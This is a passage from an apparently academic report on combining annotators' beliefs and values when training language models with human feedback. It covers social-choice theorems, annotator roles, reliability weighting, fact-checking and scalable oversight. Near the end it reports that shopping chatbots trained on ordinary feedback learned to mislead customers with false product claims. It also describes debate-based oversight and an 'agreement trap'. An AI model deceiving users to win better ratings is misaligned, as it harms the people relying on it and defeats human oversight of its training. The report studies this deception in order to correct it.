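Because one model has to answer everyone, a developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result, even after annotators have explained themselves and argued with each other. Pooled training combines annotators' votes, each of which reflects both beliefs and values. A developer who has asked about beliefs and values separately could instead combine each set on its own and work out the choice from the two results. The two approaches can give different answers, even when every annotator votes the same way.

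### Harsanyi's theorem and shared beliefs

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility and that society does the same. He also assumed a form of the Pareto principle, which is that society should adopt any preference that everyone shares. It follows that society's utility function, u₀, is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

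u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

This theorem applies to the crash diet example once all four annotators accept annotator 1's beliefs. Response A is then better than B by 0.3 points for each of annotators 1, 2 and 3, and worse by 0.5 points for annotator 4. If everyone counts equally, the total is 0.4 points in favor of A. If annotator 4 counts double, the total is 0.1 points in favor of B. The theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count. Adding up the points also assumes that a point means the same to every annotator, which their votes can't show.

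Harsanyi's theorem covers only people who agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler consider this restrictive in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), since people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them. In this report's terms, the theorem applies to terminal disagreements but not to factual or instrumental ones.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, that the theorem can't simply be extended to people with different beliefs. Suppose society must have its own probabilities and utilities, maximize expected utility, and adopt every unanimous preference. Mongin explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) that society must then copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, no rule meets all the requirements.

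For example, Carla thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and David thinks the chance is 30%. Some bets on the weather affect only Carla, and David doesn't mind how they turn out. Under the Pareto principle, society must rank these bets as Carla does, which requires using her 70%. It must likewise use David's 30% for bets that affect only him. Society can't use both probabilities, so it has to give no weight to what one of them wants.

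Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves a similar result for people with vague beliefs, who consider many probabilities plausible to varying degrees. Unless everyone finds the same probabilities most plausible, society has to ignore somebody, even if the differences are slight.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler blame the Pareto principle. In their example, two men have agreed to fight a duel to the death, though either can back out. Each man gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If p is the chance he gives himself of winning, he wants to fight if

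p − 5 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If both men are 90% sure of winning, both want the duel, and the Pareto principle tells society to want it too.

But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. Whoever wins, the average of the two men's utilities is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, compared with 0 for no duel. A society that counts the men equally would therefore prefer no duel, whatever it believed about who would win.

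Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice because their differences in belief and values cancel out. In a political example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favor requiring a two-thirds majority because each side believes it has one.

Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that society should forbid the duel, only that the men's agreement is no reason to approve of it. They therefore restrict the Pareto principle to options on which beliefs don't conflict. They call an option a lottery if all individuals agree on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Writing ∼ᵢ for person i's indifference and ∼₀ for society's, their restricted Pareto condition is:

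for all lotteries a and b, if a ∼ᵢ b for every person i, then a ∼₀ b

They prove that this condition holds if and only if society's probabilities P₀ and utilities u₀ are each a weighted sum of the individual ones:

P₀ = v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ, where v₁ + … + vₙ = 1

u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

The proof assumes that every individual and society as a whole maximize expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as necessary. It starts with an event that every individual considers 50% likely. One bet pays a prize if the event happens, and another pays the same prize if it doesn't. Every individual is indifferent between the two bets, so society must be indifferent too, and therefore must also consider the event 50% likely.

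Now suppose that every individual considers events F and G equally likely but society doesn't. Because events can be divided finely, there is another event whose probability is halfway between those of F and "not G", both for each individual and for society. Every individual would consider this event 50% likely but society wouldn't, which contradicts the first step. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities, and a similar argument shows that it is a weighted sum of them. For the utilities, events whose probabilities everyone agrees on can be used to construct lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem applies.

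The theorem does not determine the weights. Some may be negative, and one person may get all the weight, unless society accepts further conditions. The weights for beliefs can also differ from the weights for utilities, so a developer could give a dietitian most of the weight on factual questions and no extra weight on values.

### Averaging in the crash diet example

Suppose two more annotators judge the request for a crash diet. As with annotators 2 and 5, the effect of reading the plan is 0.05 and the cutoff for choosing A is 0.5. Annotator 6 cares a lot about harm but thinks the plan is almost certainly safe. Annotator 7 thinks the plan is almost certainly dangerous but hardly cares about harm.

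| | Weight on harm | Chance of danger | Expected extra harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 6 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 | A |
| Annotator 7 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | A |
| Average weight and belief | 52.5 | 0.475 | 1.25 | B |

Both annotators choose A, but combining their average weight with their average belief gives B, because the averages combine each annotator's weight with the other's belief as well as their own. About 90% of the 1.25 comes from pairing annotator 6's concern about harm with annotator 7's belief that the plan is dangerous. Neither annotator holds both views, but someone who did would strongly prefer B.

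Whether B is better depends on how dangerous the plan really is. With a weight of 52.5, the expected harm exceeds 0.5 when the chance of danger is above about 19%. If annotator 6 is right that the chance is 5%, both annotators have good reason to choose A, but averaging wrongly gives B. The developer could avoid this by giving annotator 6's belief nine times the weight of annotator 7's, but would first need a reason to think annotator 6 knows more.

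A milder rule would accept the annotators' choice. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept a unanimous preference if some single belief would justify it for everyone. In one of their examples, Alice gives Bob her banana for his apple because they have different tastes, and neither has to be wrong. By contrast, when Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil, the bet makes sense for both only because their forecasts differ.

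Under this rule, annotators 6 and 7 are more like the fruit traders than the duelists, because both would still choose A if they both believed that the chance of danger was 5%. No shared belief could make both duelists want to fight. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing what anyone believes. It is also lenient for that reason. A unanimous vote for A would pass even if a dietitian had just found that the plan had a 90% chance of being dangerous.

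Averaging does no better when the annotators disagree. The original four give harm an average weight of 40. On average, they think that the plan has a 0.35 chance of being dangerous and that reading A raises the chance of dangerous use by 0.10.

| Beliefs used with the average weight of 40 | Expected extra harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average beliefs | 40 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 1.4 | B |
| Annotator 1's beliefs, if correct | 40 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.4 | A |

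Strictly, the 2004 theorem requires multiplying each annotator's two beliefs together to get the probability of the harmful outcome, then averaging those probabilities. The expected harm is then 1.1, and the choice is the same.

If annotator 1's beliefs are correct, the average is wrong because annotators 2 and 3 each pull it far from the truth on one belief. Checking the facts would remove their errors, but averaging keeps them in the group's result. The median would work better, since three of the four annotators are right about the danger and three are right about the effect on users. But if annotator 2 is right about the danger, the median is further from the truth than the average. Choosing between these rules requires some idea of who is likely to be wrong.

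For values, a median has a different drawback, which is that it can ignore how extreme a weight is. The median weight on harm is 20, and it would still be 20 if annotator 4's weight were 1,000. It is reasonable to discard an extreme belief that is probably a mistake, but an extreme weight on harm may not be a mistake, so the developer would need a moral or political reason to discard it.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

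Even a unanimous belief can be a poor guide. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn was more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

If 10% of the balls are white, someone who has drawn a white ball will think there is a 10% chance that the other person did too, and so a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. If both people report 10%, the average is 10%. But each would report 10% only after drawing a white ball, so the observer can work out that both did and that the number is certainly even.

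*Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) calls a related problem "complementary ignorance" and argues from it against averaging beliefs. Annotators could easily have this problem. Suppose the user who wants the crash diet mentions taking a heart medicine. One annotator knows that the tea in the plan is a strong laxative, and another knows that strong laxatives are dangerous with that medicine. Each therefore thinks the plan is fairly safe, and so their average estimate is also that it is fairly safe. If they talked, both would consider it dangerous. A developer should therefore collect what annotators know along with their estimates.

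Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that there is no reason to expect one theorem to settle both what a group should believe, which is a problem about knowledge, and how much each person's welfare should count, which is a problem about ethics. They prove separate results for the two problems. The first result leads to a weighted sum of utilities without restricting the group's beliefs, so the group can adopt the beliefs of whoever has the best evidence. This seems a better model for developers than the 2004 theorem, which requires them to build the group's beliefs from the annotators' beliefs.

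### The doctrinal paradox

Separate aggregation can overrule a unanimous group even if its members have the same values. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the basic problem in 1986, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) gives a stark version in which three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused harm through that negligence.

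| | Duty? | Negligence? | Caused harm? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even when every judge on a court thinks the defendant owes nothing, the defendant can still have to pay if the court takes a majority vote on each question in the case and then applies the law to the results.

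The same thing can happen with probabilities. In another of Nehring's examples, two investors share a project that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor thinks the first event has a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, and the other thinks the reverse. Both put the chance of success at 9% and want to decline. Averaging their beliefs about each event gives each event a 50% chance and the project a 25% chance of success, which favors investing. Averaging annotators' beliefs about the danger of a diet separately from their beliefs about its users could likewise reverse a conclusion that all the annotators share.

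Courts could avoid Nehring's first case by requiring more than two-thirds of the judges to agree on each question. No such fix exists for many decisions that are more complicated. Suppose a decision depends on at least five yes-or-no questions, and no single answer is necessary or sufficient for a "yes" overall. Nehring proves that every rule that combines the answers question by question, other than letting one person decide, will sometimes contradict a unanimous group.

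### Is it legitimate to overrule everyone?

If every annotator prefers response A, a developer who trains the model to give B seems to be ignoring them. This is a serious objection to separating facts from values.

Mongin replies that a shared preference isn't by itself a reason for anything. Someone deciding on behalf of a group should look at the members' reasons, and in cases of spurious unanimity those reasons conflict. His example is a poor country considering a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, and others want it because they expect that way of life to survive. Mongin thinks an organization deciding whether to pay for the bridge shouldn't count their agreement as a reason to build it.

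The reply is weaker than it may look, because conflicting reasons don't support the opposite choice either. Mongin says that spurious unanimity leaves the observer without a verdict. So a developer who learns that annotators 6 and 7 agree for incompatible reasons has grounds to check how dangerous the diet is, but not yet to choose B.

Mongin extends the argument to people who agree on all the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but both groups think the bridge is worth it overall. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too. That seems too strict for AI training. People with different values often have to settle on something each side can accept, as the activists and fundamentalist Christians in Colorado did on HIV policy, and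 such an agreement doesn't depend on anyone being wrong.

Nehring offers a more useful test, based on what the deciders have at stake. If the two investors are risking their own money, it would be paternalistic to make them invest against their unanimous wishes. If they are trustees for a child, their own preferences have no special standing, and their judgments matter only as information about what would be best for the child. Nehring thinks that averaging the trustees' beliefs could then justify investing. He acknowledges the odd consequence that a trustee acting alone, with the same 9% estimate, should decline.

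Paid annotators are usually more like trustees, because someone else will read the response and perhaps go on the diet. So overruling them is easier to justify than overruling people who are choosing how their own assistant should talk to them. The case is less clear when annotators come from the group the model will serve, because they are then partly deciding for themselves.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the opposite approach and keep the Pareto principle. They imagine Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to the 20 they would get from sharing. Critch and Russell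 prove that a robot that satisfies the Pareto principle has to give more weight over time to the owner whose predictions come true.

This could be a sensible contract between owners who know about each other's beliefs and agree to bet on them, but it would be a strange way to train a chatbot. Annotator 2's concern about harm would count for less because annotator 2 had been wrong about a diet, even though a factual mistake about diets is no reason to give someone's values less weight.

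*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that shared uncertainty can be spurious as well. In one example, Ann and Bob both think that the chance of an event is between 20% and 80%. If the event happens, Ann gains 30 points from a reform and Bob loses 70. If it doesn't, Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Keeping the current policy gives both of them 0.

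Neither Ann nor Bob will say that the current policy is at least as good as the reform. Ann is reluctant because the chance might be 80%, in which case she would expect to gain 10 points from the reform, and Bob because it might be 20%. Yet whatever happens, the reform costs the two of them an average of 20 points each. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always respects such shared reluctance usually has to ignore all but one person's tastes, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities plausible.

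They avoid this result by respecting shared reluctance only when people rank the relevant outcomes in the same way. Society then keeps a range of beliefs broad enough to reflect every combination of the individuals' plausible beliefs. This suggests that a developer shouldn't read four annotator votes of "no clear preference" as agreement that two responses are equally good, and should keep a range of estimates where experts are unsure. Within the dietitians' earlier range of 15% to 40%, the average weight of 40 favors A below 25% and B above it, so the evidence doesn't yet settle the choice.

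### Three roles for annotators

The theorems are about how to combine people's beliefs and values, not why a developer should listen to annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

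Each role calls for different choices throughout the process:

| Role | Whom to select | Example of a question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers or with other annotators | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare with other annotators | One label, such as the majority's, is usually enough |
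| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Record the share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Majority rule appears in two of the rows for different reasons. For facts, it is justified by Condorcet's jury theorem. If annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time. So a developer should use majority rule for facts only when annotators are likely to know the answer, and prefer a few experts when they aren't. For authority, majority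 rule has to be justified as a fair way to settle a dispute, and Coyne notes that this is easier when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others.

Existing projects use all three roles, often implicitly. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project mainly under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one criterion for choosing annotators was agreeing with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants was closer to the evidence model, since the researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Jury learning, in which the developer decides which groups' judgments count and in what proportions, is closer to authority.

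Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting the data. A developer who wants the public's views but removes annotators who disagree with the designers will mostly get the designers' views. HelpSteer3 keeps the three judgments that agree most, which makes sense for checking facts but would measure values poorly. Coyne also warns that a company could present its own decisions as the public's and so appear less responsible for any harm they cause.

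Some combinations are coherent. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because the jurors were chosen fairly. But it is inconsistent to give annotators authority independent of the designers and then overrule them whenever the designers disagree.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate pipelines, each with its own annotators, questions and rules. Experts would judge whether a medication dose is correct. A company could settle matters of style, because it has an interest in how its product sounds and other people have little standing to object. The developer would collect evidence about community standards to judge offensiveness, and would give authority over political controversies to a representative group.

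These categories partly match the three kinds of disagreement. Factual and instrumental disagreements call for evidence, though perhaps nobody has good evidence about what users will do. Terminal disagreements usually call for authority, or for extension in minor matters such as style. Coyne acknowledges that the choice depends on one's metaethics, such as whether one thinks moral questions have correct answers. Someone who agrees with Kant or Parfit that reason can judge ends might treat some terminal disagreements as matters for evidence too.

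A question's topic isn't enough to assign it to a pipeline. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne recommends the authority model because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. It would be clearer to ask separately who won and whether the model should answer, so that a representative group could decide the second question without also voting on the first.

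Separate pipelines leave open how much each should count in the final reward. Coyne points out that every developer who trains on a single reward already faces this problem, since combining several qualities into one score gives each some weight, whether or not anyone chose it. Coyne adds that the choice of weights is a question for extension, evidence or authority. This doesn't settle how to choose among the three or what the weights should be.

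The problem is smaller when one pipeline supplies the facts and another supplies the values to apply to them. If experts estimate the probabilities for the crash diet and the public sets the weight on harm, as in Adelman's approach, the formula combines the two, and nobody has to decide how much weight experts get relative to the public. The public still has to say how it would trade harm against freedom, because asking about each value separately would leave the developer to set their relative weight.

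No formula helps when two pipelines reflect competing values. A company might want its chatbot to sound cheerful, while a representative sample of people thinks it is irresponsible to be cheerful about extreme dieting. Coyne's scheme would let the company decide matters of style and the public decide contested values, but the company and the public could disagree about whether the chatbot's tone is a matter of style or a contested value.

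## How should disagreements over facts and means be handled in training?

If factual and instrumental disagreements call for evidence, as Coyne suggests, developers still have to decide how to gather it and how it should change the training data. The easiest option is to keep counting votes. This works for some factual questions, and mathematicians have known since the 18th century when to expect it to work.

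### When a majority can be trusted

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, assumes that one of two answers is correct, that all voters have the same chance of picking it, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For five annotators who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

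10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five correct votes. The majority is right 84% of the time if p is 70%, but only 32% of the time if p is 40%.

Independence is usually the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time about three-quarters of diets, but only 10% of the time about the rest, because a popular website has misled most of them. Each annotator is right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 84% of the time, but here it is right only about 75% of the time. A majority of a thousand would do no better, since it would be wrong about nearly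 every diet on the website.

Real fact-checking shows a similar shortfall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Tied votes, which the researchers counted as "inaccurate", may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from sentences that most people misjudged.

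AI judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth about 1.4 judges. A developer who gets the same verdict from all three therefore has good evidence, but mostly because each is accurate, and little of it comes from their agreement.

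An "error" in this study is any departure from the reference label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the same three models matched the label only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Some of those shared errors may reflect shared values, if the models weigh harm differently from the people who chose the labels.

### Weighting annotators by their reliability

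If some annotators know more than others, it makes sense to give their votes more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this in 1979 that doesn't require knowing any of the right answers:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that annotator gives each answer when another is true.
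3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that answer k is true is proportional to

π(k) × C₁(k, answer 1) × C₂(k, answer 2) × …

where π(k) is how common k is overall, and Cⱼ(k, answer j) is how often annotator j gives that answer when k is true.

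The method works well when a question has a correct answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators sorting shop products into price categories. Two of them were hostile and usually gave the wrong answer. With five annotators per product, the method recovered the right category 94.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the hostile ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

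This method, like the reliability parameter β described earlier, fails when annotators differ in their values. Suppose three cautious annotators and two permissive ones judge 100 pairs, and everyone clicks on the wrong response 5% of the time. On 60 pairs, all five favor the same response. The other 40 involve risky requests, where the cautious annotators favor refusing and the permissive ones favor helping. The method starts from the majority, so it treats refusing as the correct answer to risky requests. It therefore rates the cautious annotators as about 95% reliable. The permissive ones match the answers it treats as correct on 95% of the 60 pairs and 5% of the 40, so it rates them as 59% reliable.

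These ratings then affect how much each annotator's vote counts on questions of fact. A vote's weight is the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right, which is about 2.9 for each cautious annotator and 0.36 for each permissive one. Suppose both permissive annotators and one cautious annotator spot a false claim about calories, and the other two cautious annotators miss it. A majority vote would get this right. Dawid and Skene's method would choose the wrong answer with about 90% confidence, because the permissive annotators' views on risky requests have reduced the weight of their votes about calories.

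Other methods for cleaning data also treat dissent as error. One popular technique looks for bad labels among those that are hardest for a model to learn. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) found that in subjective data, these hard-to-learn labels tend to be minority opinions.

The remedy is to estimate annotators' reliability only from factual questions, preferably including some with known answers, and to apply the resulting weights only to such questions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, set the method's starting estimates using 400 items that people had already labeled. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes how a good annotator can look unreliable when bad annotators labeled most of the same items, and known answers also help with this problem.

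### Checking instead of voting

Developers have little reason to put a factual question to a vote when someone can look up the answer. The traditional way to check is to ask an expert, but experts often disagree in their overall verdicts. In both 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Reviewers' overall verdicts depend on what they think is important as well as on whether the paper is correct. A developer should therefore ask a dietitian how many calories a diet plan provides or how often people faint on it, rather than which response is better.

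AI systems with access to a search engine can now do much of this checking. Jain and colleagues built one that splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

| Who judges the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
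| AI checker, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People improved the result because they were right more often than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Seeing only the evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes by following it. In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. The reference labels came from other, more careful human raters, so these figures measure agreement with people who could also be wrong.

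Search also helps AI judges of preference pairs, though how much depends on the judge. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted errors in one answer of each pair of long factual answers. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o preferred the answer without planted errors 63% of the time, and adding web search raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, search raised the rate only from 78% to 80%. Human annotators preferred the answer without planted errors about 77% of the time, excluding ties.

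An AI critic can list what is wrong with a response and leave the verdict to people. AI critics have become good at this even in specialized fields. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some by the papers' original reviewers and some by AI. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and then whether it came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those of each paper's best-rated human reviewer.

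The first two questions are similar to those suggested earlier for annotators' written reasons, so developers could use AI critics to supply more reasons for annotators to judge. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They also repeated each other more (21% overlap between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two human ones), so adding AI critics brings in few new points.

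A shared critique can also make annotators agree for the wrong reason. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have informed them, or it may only have anchored them to one view. Eight ratings are too few to tell which, but a developer who saw only the closer scores might think a factual disagreement had been resolved.

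Checking also gives power to whoever does it. Since a dietitian's estimate can decide the vote on the crash diet, a company that wanted fewer refusals could get them by choosing lenient dietitians, without overruling anybody's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by David Estlund against rule by experts. He argues that even if some people are more competent than others, nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out can fairly object to being ruled by those who are chosen.

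This objection is weak for calorie counts, which anyone can redo, but stronger for predictions about users, where there may be no recognized experts. Developers can limit the checker's power by publishing the evidence along with the finding and letting annotators on both sides of a dispute nominate checkers.

### Two models that look for the source of their disagreement

Some factual questions are too hard for the people supervising a model to check, even with a search engine. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight." One well-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. However, each debater tries to persuade the judge whether or not it has the better case.

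*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested an alternative based on human mediation. Two "consultant" models that have given different answers read each other's arguments. Each tries to identify the crux, the premise or step they disagree about, and then reconsiders how confident it is. It can keep its answer or adopt the other one. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and then the judge reads the whole exchange and answers.

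The test used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which the consultants had disagreed. The judges were much weaker models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both consultants advise the judge independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's original answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set, but this advantage disappeared with stronger judges. Always taking the stronger consultant's first answer would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution, but that requires knowing which consultant is stronger.

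The consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. These figures imply that on more than a third of the questions, both consultants settled on a wrong answer that one of them had originally rejected. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap".

The procedure assumes that a correct answer exists and that the consultants are honest. The researchers chose questions for which exactly one consultant had the correct answer. If two models disagreed about the crash diet because they weighed harm differently, they might still converge, but there would be no answer key to show that one had given in. So this method should not be used on whole preference pairs.

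Searching for a crux could still be useful without the push for agreement. Two models could go through the arguments for each response and report the first point on which they differ. If they differ on whether the diet provides enough protein, the developer can check, but checking won't settle a disagreement about how much the user's freedom matters.

### Showing annotators the consequences

Disagreements over means are about forecasts, such as how many users will follow a crash diet dangerously after reading response A. Researchers can test these forecasts on real users or, more cheaply, on simulated ones.

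Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot can see the price and features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. Normally, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when they can only guess how well the product will suit them. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rating comes after another model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs.

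The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each task, rated by a large language model instead of a person. The chatbots trained on ordinary feedback learned to mislead customers. One claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to act as customers for one of two shopping chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, and could then return the purchase. The researchers calculated each participant's "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

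| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Annotators who judged only the conversations would have rated the two chatbots about equally. Everyone had been told what to look for in a product, so the difference in later ratings comes from people's mistaken expectations, not from different ends.

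Simulated outcomes inherit the simulator's errors, but Liang and colleagues argue that these do less damage than an annotator's. A chatbot can get a better rating by making an annotator too optimistic, but it can't influence a simulator that works out the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said. This removes the incentive to deceive, but it doesn't make the simulator accurate. If the simulator assumes that reading a diet plan raises the chance of dangerous use by 0.05 when the real figure is 0.25, everyone who sees its results will underestimate the risk. Annotators guessing for themselves would at least disagree, and the developer could see that the risk was uncertain.

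A simulator can also become less accurate during training, because the model starts producing responses unlike those the simulator was built on. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this in a different setting, where a model proposes AI experiments and a simulator predicts how well they will work. The gap between predicted and real rewards rose to about 2.0 after 96 training steps when the simulator stayed fixed. When the researchers repeatedly corrected the simulator using real results, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128. For a chatbot, correcting the simulator this way would mean regularly following up with some real users.

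Rare harms cause another problem, which the shopping study avoided because customers could always find out whether a product was suitable. By annotator 1's estimates, response A leads to harm in 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.10) and response B in 1%. If annotators see one simulated user for each response, neither user is harmed about 97% of the time. Annotator 4, who puts a weight of 100 on harm, would prefer B given the true frequencies, but would pick A about 98% of the time after seeing individual outcomes, because A is better whenever its user is unharmed. Training on those choices would strongly favor A. Annotators should therefore see totals, such as 20 of 1,000 users harmed for A and 10 of 1,000 for B.

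### Trials, forecasts and bets

Real outcomes are better than simulated ones where developers can get them. Users' next messages are the easiest to collect. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model the user's reply, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction, and checks which parts of the original response the model now assigns a lower probability. Training then discourages those parts. This catches problems that users notice right away but can miss later ones, since someone who faints two weeks into a diet probably won't return to the conversation to report it.

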